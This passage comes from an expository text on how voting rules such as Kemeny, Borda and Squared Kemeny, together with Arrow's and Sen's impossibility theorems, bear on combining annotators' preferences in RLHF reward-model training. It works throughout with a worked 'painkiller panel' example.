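Since p is more than one half, this is largest for the ranking with the most agreements, which is the Kemeny ranking. For the painkiller panel, A-B-C has 10 more agreements than B-A-C, so with p at 60% it is again about 58 times more likely to have produced the votes. (Judgements that are independent from pair to pair could make a single voter's preferences circular. The Mallows model, which Boehmer and colleagues use in simulations, avoids this by making a whole ranking less likely the further it is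 from the correct one, and it also leads to Kemeny's rule.)

On this account, a large margin lets us be confident about which option is better, but it doesn't measure how much better that option is. If the split is 550–450 among 1,000 annotators instead of 55–45 among 100, the ratio rises from 58 to more than 10¹⁷, but the improvement from B to A stays the same size. Developers make a similar mistake when they treat a fitted probability as a measure of how important a difference is.

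The account also assumes that there is a correct order, which people can get wrong. Young (1995), in *Optimal Voting Rules*, contrasts this older view of voting, as a way of pooling information, with the modern view of it as a way of pooling preferences and values. Some annotation resembles a jury's work. If annotators disagree about which of two summaries contains fewer factual errors, they cannot all be right, so it makes sense to treat a minority's votes as probable mistakes. But the 15 annotators who take a medicine that interacts with the painkiller want C because it is better for them. They are not mistaken, and evidence that most people want something else doesn't bear on how much they would lose.

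Even where there is a correct order, Kemeny's rule may not suit a developer who only wants the best response, because it finds the most likely ranking. *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (Young, 1988) notes that the Borda count is sometimes better at identifying the best response. The painkiller panel is such a case if annotators are right only 51% of the time and all six rankings were equally likely beforehand. A-B-C is still the most likely ranking, about 1.5 times as likely as B-A-C. But B comes first in two fairly likely rankings, B-A-C and B-C-A, while the only other ranking with A first, A-C-B, is very unlikely. Adding up the probabilities gives B about a 50% chance of being the best response and A about 47%.

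The likelihood argument also favours Kemeny's rule only if every pair is equally hard to judge. Suppose annotators are right 60% of the time about options that are neighbours in the correct order, and 69% of the time about options two places apart. A vote about the more distant pair is then about twice as strong as evidence. Counting these votes double gives B-A-C a total of 45 + 55 + 2 × 85 = 270 and A-B-C a total of 55 + 85 + 2 × 55 = 250. In general, if the log odds of a correct judgement grow in proportion to the number of places between two options, the most likely ranking is the Borda ranking.

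### Why the Borda count and Kemeny's rule disagree

Kemeny's rule and the Borda count both use the same pairwise matrix, since an option's Borda score is its total pairwise wins. They can still disagree, as in Condorcet's example of 81 voters ranking Peter, Paul and Jack. Peter beats Paul 41–40 and Jack 60–21, so he is the Condorcet winner and comes first under Kemeny's rule. Paul has the higher Borda score, 109 to 101, because he beats Jack 69–12. According to Young, Condorcet objected that the Borda count decides between Peter and Paul using votes about Jack, which he considered irrelevant.

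Zwicker (2018), in *Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules*, describes a more general way to locate the disagreement. Let β(x) be the sum of option x's head-count margins against all the others, which ranks the options in the same order as their Borda scores. The margin of x over y then splits into two parts,

$$\text{margin}(x,y) = \frac{\beta(x) - \beta(y)}{m} + c(x,y)$$

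where the numbers c(x, y) form a pattern of pure cycles. They sum to zero for each option, so they contribute nothing to anyone's Borda score.

For the painkiller responses, β is 20 for A, 60 for B and −80 for C.

| Pair | Head-count margin | Borda part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | +10 | −13⅓ | +23⅓ |
| B over C | +70 | +46⅔ | +23⅓ |
| C over A | −10 | −33⅓ | +23⅓ |

In the Borda part, B leads A by 13⅓. In the cyclic part, A leads B, B leads C, and C leads A, each by 23⅓. Adding the two parts gives A's majority of 10 over B. Kemeny's rule uses both parts and the Borda count uses only the Borda part, so they choose different responses here. Zwicker calls a cycle like this hidden, because the majorities don't form one. When the cyclic part is zero, the two rules always agree.

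The cyclic part comes from the same source as the trios of rankings that Saari wanted to cancel. Each person who ranks the options A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B adds one third of a vote to the cycle in one direction, and each person with one of the other three rankings adds one third in the opposite direction. In this panel, 85 people add to one direction and 15 to the other, so the cyclic part is (85 − 15)/3, or 23⅓ votes. There is a real dispute about whether to keep or discard this part when counting people's judgements. But both parts consist entirely of head counts, so a developer would not learn how much anyone cares by settling it.

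### Influence in proportion to weight

When more than half of the people submit the same ranking, that ranking agrees with the majority on every pair. Kemeny's rule therefore returns it unchanged, and the other rankings have no effect on the result. This happens in the painkiller panel, where 55 annotators submit A-B-C.

Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024), in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, argue that this is the wrong behaviour for many uses. They imagine someone who sorts hotels with 60% of the weight on price, 30% on reviews and 10% on location. Kemeny's rule would sort the hotels by price alone. They recommend squaring each distance before adding it up, so that the rule selects the ranking R that minimises

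$$\sum_i \text{swap}(R_i, R)^2$$

Kemeny proposed this rule alongside the better-known one. Young and the mathematician Arthur Levenglick dismissed it in 1978 because it doesn't always elect the Condorcet winner, and hardly anyone studied it afterwards.

The three leading rankings in the painkiller example compare as follows.

| Group ranking | Distance from the 55 (A-B-C) | Distance from the 30 (B-C-A) | Distance from the 15 (C-B-A) | Total distance | Total squared distance |
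|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | 0 | 2 | 3 | 105 | 255 |
| B-A-C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 115 | 145 |
| B-C-A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 125 | 235 |

Squared Kemeny picks B-A-C by a wide margin. The 15 annotators whose ranking is the exact reverse of A-B-C add 15 × 9 = 135 to that ranking's sum of squared distances, more than half of the total. B-A-C is one step from the largest group's ranking and at most two steps from anyone's.

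With only two distinct rankings, Squared Kemeny divides the disputed pairs in proportion to each ranking's support, apart from rounding. Suppose a share w of people submit one ranking, the rest submit another, and the two differ on d pairs. If the group ranking overrules the first group on k of these pairs, it overrules the second on d − k. Ordinary Kemeny minimizes wk + (1 − w)(d − k), which is linear in k, so the minimum is at one end and the larger group wins every pair. Squared Kemeny minimizes wk² + (1 − w)(d − k)², which gives k = (1 − w)d. For six hotels in New Haven, the rankings by price and by user score differed on 10 pairs. With 70% of the weight on price, Squared Kemeny followed the price ranking on 7 of them and the score ranking on 3.

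Lederer and colleagues prove that Squared Kemeny is the only rule that divides two rankings proportionally, treats all options alike, lets a large enough group determine the outcome, and satisfies reinforcement. Reinforcement means that if two groups separately arrive at some of the same rankings, the combined group selects exactly those. Young and Levenglick had already shown that reinforcement, equal treatment of options and a Condorcet condition uniquely identify the ordinary Kemeny rule. Choosing between the two rules therefore largely means deciding whether to follow majorities or share influence.

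With more than two rankings, the guarantee is looser. Let D = m(m − 1)/2 be the largest possible distance. If a share α of people submit the same ranking, the distance d between it and the Squared Kemeny ranking satisfies

$$d \le \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}\; D$$

The bound follows from comparing the selected ranking with the group's own ranking. The group's ranking has an average squared distance of at most (1 − α)D² from people's rankings, because it is at distance zero from a share α of them and at most D from the rest. The selected ranking, at distance d from the group's, has an average squared distance of at least αd². Its average cannot be higher than that of the group's ranking, so αd² ≤ (1 − α)D². For a group of 80%, the selected ranking can therefore disagree with the group's on at most half of all pairs. For a group of 50% or less, the bound does not limit disagreement at all.

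A second bound covers the average distance from any group with share α, whether or not its members agree. It is D/(2√α) plus a term that becomes negligible as the number of options grows. With many options, the rule therefore cannot return the exact reverse of a ranking held by more than a quarter of the people. The bound does not rule this out for smaller groups, and in calculations with six options, Lederer and colleagues found that the rule can exactly reverse a ranking held by about 17% of people. They describe the profiles that produce this as very complicated, so it may be rare, but it shows that the rule is only approximately proportional.

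A more ordinary test ranked 25 cities with 40% of the weight on GDP per person, 30% on air quality and 30% on sunshine. The first seven cities in the Kemeny ranking were the seven richest, in order of wealth, because GDP decides every pair on which air quality and sunshine disagree, despite having less than half of the weight. Under Squared Kemeny, sunny Dubai rose from eleventh to fifth and Paris fell from ninth to eighteenth.

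Squared Kemeny also uses information that the pairwise matrix doesn't contain. Suppose 40 annotators rank the painkiller responses A-B-C, 15 rank them B-A-C, 30 rank them B-C-A and 15 rank them C-A-B. Every cell of the matrix is the same as in the original panel, so Kemeny's rule and the Borda count give the same results as before. But the squared distances to the annotators' rankings now total 195 for A-B-C and 205 for B-A-C, so Squared Kemeny switches to A-B-C.

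None of this additional information measures strength of preference. A weight in this rule is a share of people, or the importance a user assigns to a criterion. Squaring gives a person more influence when the group's ranking is far from hers, which assumes that everyone's dissatisfaction rises with the square of the distance, and at the same rate. The 15 annotators who need C gain some influence because their ranking is unusual, but C still comes last, and they would gain just as much influence if they preferred C only slightly. Lederer and colleagues acknowledge that ranking hotels by price discards information in the prices. They see an advantage in not having to decide how many dollars equal one point of user rating, which is much the same difficulty as comparing utilities between people.

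### Weighing disagreements by position or by set

Another criticism of swap distance is that it counts all pairs equally. For a search engine, swapping the two best pages matters more than swapping the two worst. In 2010, Ravi Kumar and Sergei Vassilvitskii proposed distances that weight disagreements differently, so that a swap near the top can count more than one near the bottom.

Gilbert, Portoleau and Spanjaard (2019), in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons in Social Choice*, reach a similar result by looking at larger sets of options. Their k-wise Kemeny rule considers every set of 2 to k options and counts a disagreement each time a person's ranking and the group ranking have different top choices in a set. It selects the group ranking with the fewest disagreements. With k = 2, this is the ordinary Kemeny rule. With k = 3, the rankings A-B-C and A-C-B have one disagreement, over the set of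 B and C. A-B-C and B-A-C have two, over the set of A and B and the set of all three.

The motivating example, taken from earlier work by Katherine Baldiga and Jerry Green, has 100 voters and three candidates. 49 voters rank the candidates 1-2-3, 48 rank them 3-2-1, and 3 rank them 2-3-1. Candidate 2 is the Condorcet winner, beating candidate 1 by 51–49 and candidate 3 by 52–48, but is the first choice of only 3 voters. The 3-wise rule returns 1-2-3, with 201 disagreements. The reverse ranking, 3-2-1, has 202, so a small change in the votes could reverse the result, but neither ranking puts first a candidate whom almost nobody likes best.

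In the painkiller panel, 55 people rank A first, 30 rank B first and 15 rank C first. The 3-wise rule adds disagreements about the first choice to the pairwise disagreements, giving A-B-C 105 + 45 = 150 and B-A-C 115 + 70 = 185. This widens A-B-C's lead from 10 to 35, whereas squaring the distances made A-B-C lose. Both methods use more than the pairwise margins, but they favor different rankings because the 3-wise rule rewards first choices and squaring penalizes large distances from individual rankings.

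Giving extra weight to the top of a ranking may be sensible when a model will show users only one response. But the weight depends on an option's position and is the same for every annotator, so it doesn't measure strength of preference. A rule that doubled the penalty for disagreeing about first place would double it for both the 55 annotators who slightly prefer A and the 15 who need C.

### Rules grouped by the information they use

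Gilbert and colleagues describe Peter Fishburn's 1977 classification, which divides rules into three groups. Rules in the first group need only the direction of each pairwise majority, rules in the second also need the margins, and the third group contains all other rules.

Copeland's rule uses only the direction of each majority. An option's score is the number of options it beats by majority minus the number that beat it. In the crime example, each policy beats one rival and loses to the other, so all three tie, although the majorities range from 33–27 to 42–18.

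Maximal lotteries use the margins but return probabilities instead of a ranking. If M(x, y) is the head-count margin of x over y, a maximal lottery gives each option x a probability p(x) such that, for every option y,

$$\sum_x p(x)\,M(x,y) \ge 0$$

An option drawn from this lottery is expected to do at least as well as any fixed rival in a pairwise vote. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability. In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the crime example gives police 60%, prison 25% and training 15%. Kemeny's rule puts police last on the same margins, so majority-based rules can disagree widely even when they use the same information.

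Scoring rules other than the Borda count also use positions. Plurality gives one point for each first place, and veto takes one away for each last place. The table below also includes rules that use more of each ranking, and the sum of utilities for comparison.

| Information used | Rule | Result for the painkiller panel |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each majority | Copeland | A-B-C |
| Head-count margins | Kemeny | A-B-C |
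| Head-count margins | Maximal lotteries | A with certainty |
| Head-count margins | Borda | B-A-C |
| Number of first places | Plurality | A-B-C |
| Number of last places | Veto | B-A-C |
| Top choice in every set of two or three | 3-wise Kemeny | A-B-C |
| Everyone's whole ranking | Squared Kemeny | B-A-C |
| Everyone's utilities | Summation | C-B-A |

Some ranking-based rules choose A and others choose B, but none chooses C. Using more of each ranking doesn't help, because a ranking doesn't show how badly 15 of the annotators need C.

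### The difficulty of computing the result

Copeland and Borda scores take little more than addition, whereas Kemeny's rule requires comparing whole rankings. Nine responses, the most that OpenAI's contractors ranked for one prompt, have 362,880 possible orders, which a computer can check quickly, while 25 responses have more than 10²⁵. Shortcuts can avoid checking every order, but John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved in 1989 that the problem is NP-hard. No known method solves every case in manageable time as the number of options grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

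Finding a Kemeny ranking is hard even when there are few people. By 2019, researchers had proved it hard for every even number of rankings from four upwards and every odd number from seven. Two rankings are easy, because either of them is a Kemeny ranking. Peters settled the remaining cases in July 2026 by proving that the problem is hard for three rankings. Adding two opposite rankings never changes the Kemeny result, so the problem is also hard for five. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the central construction in about four hours, building on its earlier solution for five rankings. Peters then simplified the proof with help from AI models and formalised it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

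The cyclic part of the margins makes the result hard to compute. Zwicker shows that when that part is zero, sorting the options by Borda score is enough. Kemeny's rule is also easy to compute whenever the majorities themselves form no cycle, because it then follows them.

Squared Kemeny and k-wise Kemeny (for any fixed k of 3 or more) are also hard to compute, even with only four rankings. In practice, Lederer and colleagues could compute Squared Kemeny reasonably efficiently for up to 80 options, given three to five randomly drawn rankings. Boehmer and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot easily verify that a published ranking is the Kemeny ranking, which is a drawback if the people who supplied the judgements want to know whether the developer counted them correctly.

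The Squared Kemeny ranking can be approximated, but a ranking with nearly the minimum total squared distance to the input rankings may not resemble it. The Kemeny ranking's total is never more than twice the minimum, yet Lederer and colleagues found cases in which it disagrees with the Squared Kemeny ranking on every pair except one.

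## Impossibility theorems, with and without strength

Each rule described so far has a defect, such as majority cycles or the Borda count's sensitivity to near-copies. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings avoids every problem of this kind. Another economist, Amartya Sen, proved in 1970 that replacing the rankings with numerical utilities doesn't help unless there is a way to compare one person's numbers with another's.

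### Arrow's theorem

Arrow considered rules that take everyone's ranking of a fixed list of options and return a ranking for the group, possibly with ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions on such a rule:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible profile.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, never a cycle.
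- Weak Pareto: if everybody prefers x to y, the group's ranking puts x above y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single person whose preferences the group's ranking always follows.
- IIA: people's views of other options don't affect how the group ranks x against y.

With at least three options and a finite number of people (two or more), no rule satisfies all five conditions. Arrow regarded them as value judgements, so the theorem does not determine which to drop.

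Majority voting fails the social ordering condition. The simplest example is Saari's three rankings, A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Whichever response the developer picks, two of the three annotators would prefer the same other response. Asking only for a single winner instead of a full ranking doesn't remove the difficulty, since *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) points to a similar theorem for rules that do this.

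### Why the conditions conflict

A standard proof uses the same cycle. A group of people is decisive over x against y if the rule ranks x above y whenever everyone in the group prefers x and everyone else prefers y. The Pareto condition makes the whole population decisive over every pair. The proof shows that any decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group.

Suppose a decisive group is split into two parts, H and K. The members of H rank three options x-y-z, the members of K rank them y-z-x, and everyone outside the group ranks them z-x-y. All of H and K prefer y to z and everyone else prefers z to y, so the rule ranks y above z. If it also ranks x above z, H has prevailed alone, because nobody else prefers x to z. If it doesn't, z ranks at least as high as x, so y ranks above x, and K has prevailed alone, because nobody else prefers y to x. By IIA, whichever part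 prevailed must prevail on the same pair in every profile where the same people take the same sides, so it is decisive over that pair.

A group H that is decisive over one pair is decisive over every pair. Suppose H is decisive over x against z, its members rank x-z-y, and everyone else puts z above both x and y. The rule ranks x above z because H is decisive, and z above y because everyone agrees, so it must rank x above y. The argument doesn't depend on how people outside H rank x against y, so by IIA their views on that pair never matter. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs. Repeatedly splitting a finite group eventually leaves one person, who is a dictator.

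IIA extends a result from one profile to all the others. Without it, a rule could follow H's preference in the first profile because of something specific to that profile. For instance, the members of H rank y between x and z there, which by Maskin's reasoning is some evidence that they strongly prefer x to z.

Arrow's framework therefore excludes strength of preference in two ways. The rule takes only rankings, so people cannot report strength directly, and IIA prevents the rule from inferring it from where they place third options. Maskin's modified condition, MIIA, removes only part of the second restriction. In the painkiller panel, 85 annotators prefer B to C and 15 prefer C to B. Under IIA, the order of B and C depends only on which annotators prefer which option, whether or not the 15 take a medicine that interacts with the drug.

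Arrow thought there was no meaningful way to say how strong one person's preference must be to outweigh another person's opposite one, though he did not deny that preferences vary in strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that rankings are easier to defend as the input to a vote than as the input to a judgement of people's welfare. A developer deciding which warnings belong in an answer about painkillers is arguably judging people's welfare.

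The economist Ian Little raised a different objection to IIA in 1952. He argued that if people's tastes change, there is no reason the new group ranking should resemble the old one in any particular way. This objection has some force when there is only one decision to make. But a developer commits to one procedure before seeing the preferences and then applies it to thousands of prompts, so she has reason to care how it behaves across profiles.

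### Sen's extension to numerical utilities

Suppose every annotator honestly reports a number for how good each response is for her, and the rule can use all the numbers. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, explains how Sen restated Arrow's conditions for this case. In Sen's version, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires that the group's ranking of two responses x and y depend only on the numbers annotators give to x and y.

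Sen then expressed the absence of interpersonal comparability as a further condition. If nobody knows how one person's scale relates to another's, the result shouldn't change when we replace each person's utilities u_i with

$$v_i(x) = \alpha_i + \beta_i\,u_i(x), \qquad \beta_i > 0$$

where each person has her own α_i and β_i. The shift α_i moves her zero point and β_i stretches her unit. If she preferred x to y twice as much as she preferred y to z before the change, she still does afterwards, so each person's relative strengths of preference survive.

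For a single pair of options, however, the change can erase everything except the order. Suppose a person gives x the utility a and y the lower utility b, and take any other two numbers a′ > b′. Setting

$$\beta = \frac{a'-b'}{a-b}, \qquad \alpha = a' - \beta a$$

turns a into a′ and b into b′. The 15 annotators who need response C value it at 1.00 and B at .10. With β = 1/18 and α = 4/9, these become .50 and .45, the utilities of someone who barely prefers C.

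If each person orders x and y the same way in two sets of reports, rescaling each person's numbers separately can turn the first set's numbers for x and y into the second set's. The rescaling cannot change the result, and by IIA the numbers for other options cannot affect the order of x and y. The rule must therefore rank x and y the same way for both sets, so it uses only the order of each person's two numbers. This is Arrow's original IIA, so his theorem applies.

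Rescaling preserves the ratios between gaps. For the 15 annotators, the gap between C and B is nine times the gap between B and A, whatever α and β are. As Roberts points out, such a comparison involves at least three options, so under IIA it can't be used to rank two. Numbers therefore help a developer only if she weakens IIA or assumes some interpersonal comparability. For example, stretching each annotator's scale to run from 0 for their least favourite response to 1 for their favourite weakens IIA, because the numbers for two responses then depend on which others are on the list.

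Different kinds of comparability lead to different rules. If differences in utility are comparable, everyone has the same β, and Roberts reports a proof from 1977 that the only rules left are weighted sums of utilities. Treating everyone alike makes the weights equal. If only levels are comparable, we can say that one annotator is worse off with A than another is with B, but not how much either would gain from a change. Treating everyone alike and giving some priority to the worse off then leads to maximin, which ranks responses by the utility of the worst-off person. Both rules pick C for the painkiller panel, where the lowest utility is 0 under A, .10 under B and .40 under C.

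Even when both levels and differences of utility can be compared between people, the choice of rule is limited. Suppose a rule treats utilities of 10 and 10 for two people as just as good as 8 and 14. Because rescaling both people's utilities in the same way must not change the ranking, the rule must also treat 9 and 12, or 6 and 18, as just as good as 10 and 10. It therefore cannot become more averse to inequality as the inequality grows.

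### Which condition each method gives up

| Method | Condition given up | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Social ordering | Majorities can form a cycle |
| Borda count | IIA | A near-copy can change the winner |
| Kemeny's rule | IIA | Votes about a third option can reverse a pair |
| Maximal lotteries | Social ordering | The result is a set of probabilities |
| Majority voting on a restricted domain | Unrestricted domain | Cycles can return if people's rankings don't fit the restriction |
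| Summed utility | Independent rescaling of each person's utilities | Everyone's strengths must be on one scale |

The Borda count and Kemeny's rule (with some way of breaking ties) satisfy all of Arrow's conditions except IIA. Condorcet's crime example shows how Kemeny's rule violates it. Voters prefer more police to longer prison sentences by 33 to 27, but the majorities form a cycle, and Kemeny's rule resolves it by ranking prison above police. If all 60 voters moved training for ex-convicts to the bottom of their rankings, the cycle would disappear and the rule would rank police above prison, even though no voter had changed their view of the two.

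Maximal lotteries give each of the three responses in the simple cycle a probability of one third. The relative probabilities of two options still depend on which other options are available. In the crime example, police gets 60% and prison gets 25%, but police would get 100% if those were the only two policies.

The best-known restricted domain requires single-peaked preferences. The options lie along a line, and each person likes an option less the further it is from her favourite on either side. Duncan Black showed that majority voting then produces no cycle. Morreau (2025) observes in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no arrangement of the options makes the three-person cycle single-peaked. If preferences over three options are single-peaked, nobody ranks the middle option last, but in the cycle each option is ranked last by someone.

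The painkiller responses fit on a line from the shortest, A, to the most cautious, C, and all 100 annotators have single-peaked preferences along it. Majority voting therefore gives a consistent ranking, A-B-C, but C, the response that 15 people badly need, comes last. Restricting the domain to single-peaked preferences removes the cycle but does not recover strength of preference.

Summed utility satisfies the numerical form of IIA, because the totals for A and B depend only on what people report for A and B. Adding the near-copy D would leave the order of A, B and C unchanged.

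### The Condorcet condition and scoring rules

The Borda count and Kemeny's rule also differ on a narrower point, consistency. This condition says that an option that comes first, alone or tied, in each of two separate groups should also come first when the groups are combined. Maskin cites Young's 1975 proof that consistency, together with equal treatment of people and of options, leads to scoring rules, which award fixed points for each position.

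Consistency is incompatible with always electing the Condorcet winner, as the painkiller example shows with its 100 original annotators and the 33 who joined later. The 33 split evenly between three rankings that form a cycle, so a rule that treats all people equally and all options equally must declare a three-way tie between the options in that group. A is the Condorcet winner among the 100, so it wins there and ties for first among the 33. Consistency then requires A to come first among all 133. But B is the Condorcet winner of the combined group, so the Condorcet condition requires B to win alone.

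No choice of points guarantees that a scoring rule will elect the Condorcet winner. In Condorcet's example with 81 voters, Peter beats both rivals head-to-head. He has 31 first places and 39 second places, while Paul has 39 first places and 31 second places, and each has 11 last places. Any scoring rule that gives more points for a first place than for a second puts Paul ahead of Peter. Treating positions as evidence of strength means accepting that the Condorcet winner will sometimes lose.

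The conflict disappears when consistency applies to whole rankings instead of winners, which is the reinforcement condition in Young and Levenglick's characterisation of Kemeny's rule. The Condorcet condition in their theorem concerns neighbours: if a majority prefers x to y, the group's ranking never puts y immediately above x. (If x and y tie, swapping them where they are neighbours must give an equally good ranking.)

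In the example above, Kemeny's rule selects A-B-C for the 100 annotators and a tie between A-C-B, C-B-A and B-A-C for the 33. The two groups share a top option but no ranking, so reinforcement doesn't constrain the result for the combined group, and the rule can select B-A-C. Supporters of Kemeny's rule have to accept that A wins among the 100, ties for first among the 33 and loses when the groups are combined.

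### Misreporting

All of this assumes that people report their true preferences. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if a rule chooses a single winner from people's rankings, accepts every profile, and allows at least three options to win, then either the rule is a dictatorship or in some profile one person can get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking.

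B wins the painkiller panel under the Borda count, but A wins if 30 of the 55 annotators whose true ranking is A-B-C report A-C-B instead. B drops from 130 points to 100, C rises from 60 to 90, and A stays at 110. The tactic is risky, because if all 55 use it, C, the response they like least, wins with 115. A single annotator can also decide the result, because after 20 have switched, A and B are tied at 110 and one more switch makes A win.

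Asking people how strongly they prefer an option gives them more ways to misreport. In a majority vote between two options, nobody gains by voting against her own preference. But when a rule adds up reported utilities, people can gain by exaggerating even if there are only two options. Maskin counts this as a reason to infer strength from rankings instead. If B and C are the only responses, C leads by 9.25 units of utility with honest reports. Ten of the 85 annotators who slightly prefer B could reverse this by reporting 1 for B and 0 for C, since each would shift the difference by .95 in B's favor.

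There are also ways around the theorem. Stanford's textbook chapter explains that when preferences are single-peaked, a rule can choose the median person's favourite without giving anyone a reason to lie. A rule that can return probabilities can pick one person at random and follow her first choice, which also gives no one a reason to lie.

Dai and Fleisig consider misreporting a less pressing concern in RLHF because there are many possible responses and the outcome is a set of scores instead of one winner. They also cite work on a simpler learning problem in which about 10% of the people supplying data had to coordinate to change the trained model substantially. Contractors who judge responses for pay probably have little to gain from coordinating. But coordination on that scale is easy to imagine if a developer invited political groups to help decide how a model discusses abortion.

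### How far the theorems apply to AI training

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, concludes from Arrow's theorem that there is no unique voting rule for training a model on human feedback while respecting democratic norms. He also uses Sen's theorem about individual rights to argue that RLHF cannot align a model with everyone. Sen showed that letting at least two people each decide some private matter can conflict with unanimous preferences.

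In Sen's example, a prudish man would most like nobody to read a scandalous book, but would rather read it himself than let his neighbour read it. His neighbour would most like him to read it, but would rather read it herself than have nobody read it. If each decides whether to read it, she does and he doesn't, though both would prefer that he read it and she didn't. Mishra's adaptation, in which two annotators judge statements about whether a political party is fascist, doesn't reproduce the conflict. The ranking that respects both annotators' rights is one annotator's own ranking, so it cannot contradict anything they agree on.

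The theorems show that each rule violates some condition in at least one profile. A rule can do so and still give good results in most profiles, and a developer may be content to give up the condition in question. The theorems therefore don't establish Mishra's conclusion that any model trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. His recommendation that developers disclose their voting rule is better supported. In his example, 30% of people rank three responses 1-2-3, 45% rank them 2-3-1 and 25% rank them 3-1-2. Response 2 has the most first places, but response 1 would beat it 55–45 in a runoff, so the public would need to know the rule to understand the result.

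Dai and Fleisig call it naive to conclude from Arrow's theorem that direct public input cannot work, because the conditions worth imposing depend on the decision. RLHF differs from an election in having sparse data, but sparsity alone doesn't avoid the theorem. A method that accepts incomplete comparisons must also handle the case in which everyone compares every pair, and the theorem applies to that case.

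Scoring new responses requires an assumption about how preferences relate to the features of a text, which could restrict the set of possible rankings. Dai and Fleisig model each annotator's utility as a weighted sum of features. If length were the only feature, annotators could only prefer longer or shorter responses, and majority preferences could not form a cycle. But with two features, three responses can form a triangle, and each of their six possible rankings then results from some choice of weights. Since reward models use far more than two features, the assumption does little to prevent cycles.

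Their adaptation of the Condorcet condition also uses strength of preference. It requires one response to score higher than another when the average difference in people's utilities favours it by more than some threshold. This is an average of strengths, although they describe it as capturing majority preference. With a low threshold, it would favour C in the painkiller panel, even though C loses both of its majority contests. The average also assumes that everyone's utilities are on one scale, an assumption Arrow rejected.

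A more promising difference is that language models produce responses with certain probabilities. Halpern and colleagues emphasise that the trained model's behaviour is what finally matters, not the reward model's ranking. If annotators' preferences among three responses form a cycle, a model could give each response a third of the time without anyone having to rank them. Standard RLHF doesn't use this freedom, because it first fits a reward model, and numerical scores always form a ranking. It therefore satisfies social ordering and has to violate another condition. Under idealised assumptions, the scores rank responses as the Borda count does, so RLHF violates IIA.

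### How often majorities form cycles

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that when no pair is tied, a reward model can score every majority's choice above its rival if and only if there is no cycle. It also proves that with three or more annotators, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows, so a developer with many responses to compare cannot count on being able to follow the majorities and ignore Arrow's theorem.

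Their simplest assumption is impartial culture, under which each annotator independently picks a ranking, with all rankings equally likely. Three annotators can rank three responses in 6³ = 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle, a probability of 1/18, or about 5.6%. If a longer list of n responses is divided into separate sets of three, the sets are independent, so the chance that none of them contains a cycle is (17/18)^(n/3). The probability of a cycle is therefore at least 43% for 30 responses and 99.7% for 300, not counting cycles that involve responses from different sets.

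*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) describes this result as a limit in which the number of annotators grows, but Liu and colleagues hold that number fixed and add responses. With three responses under impartial culture, adding annotators raises the probability of a cycle only from 5.6% to about 8.8%.

Impartial culture also assumes too little agreement, since it implies that two annotators agree on a pair only half the time, while OpenAI's contractors agreed about 73% of the time. Liu and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to the Luce model, which allows some responses to be better than others. Each response i has a positive weight λ_i, and the weights stay between two fixed bounds however many responses there are. Each annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second from the remaining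 responses in the same way, and so on.

The theorem is less alarming under this model, because its cycles arise from small panels being noisy samples of a larger population. An annotator ranks i above j with probability λ_i/(λ_i + λ_j), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with ln λ as the score, so a reward model can represent the population's preferences exactly. If the weights differ and the list of responses is fixed, adding annotators makes cycles disappear, because the response with the higher weight in each pair eventually wins the majority vote. Lasting cycles would have to come from groups of people who want different things, as in Condorcet's crime example, and the theorem doesn't show how common such cases are.

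A cycle among poor responses would hardly matter to a developer who only wants the best one. Liu and colleagues show that a Condorcet winner also becomes unlikely as responses are added, but much more slowly. Its probability shrinks roughly as 1/√n with three annotators, and at a rate close to 1/n with a large odd number of them.

When a cycle does exist, Dong and colleagues measure how much it raises a reward model's loss. Suppose two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To match these shares, a Bradley-Terry model would need a score gap of ln 2, or about .69, for each pair, but gaps around a loop must add up to zero. The model does best by giving all three responses the same score. Its average loss is then .69, compared with .64 for a model that could predict the true shares.

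The error also depends on which responses the reward model can tell apart. A model with a crude representation treats many responses as identical, which loses information but hides cycles among them. A richer representation recovers the information but exposes more cycles, which no set of scores can fit. Dong and colleagues tested this on people's ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and comparisons of chatbot answers, and the total error was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size.

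## Why standard reward-model training ranks responses by Borda score

A developer who fits a Bradley-Terry reward model to many people's comparisons in effect chooses a voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, the fitted scores rank responses in the same order as the Borda count. Their two-step proof shows which conditions matter, which helps explain what happens when real training departs from them.

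### Predicted wins equal observed wins

Take a single prompt, and let P(x, y) be the share of annotators who prefer response x to response y. Suppose the developer compares every pair equally often, has unlimited data, and can give each response any score without affecting the others. Apart from a constant factor, the average training penalty is then

$$L(r) = -\sum_{x \neq y} P(x,y)\,\log \sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big)$$

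At the lowest point of this penalty, a small change in any one score makes no difference, so the derivative with respect to each score is zero. For response x, this means

$$\sum_{y \neq x} \sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big) = \sum_{y \neq x} P(x,y)$$

The left side adds up the model's predicted wins for x against every other response. The right side adds up x's actual wins, which gives its Borda score divided by the number of annotators. The fitted model therefore matches each response's total, even if it gets some individual pairs wrong.

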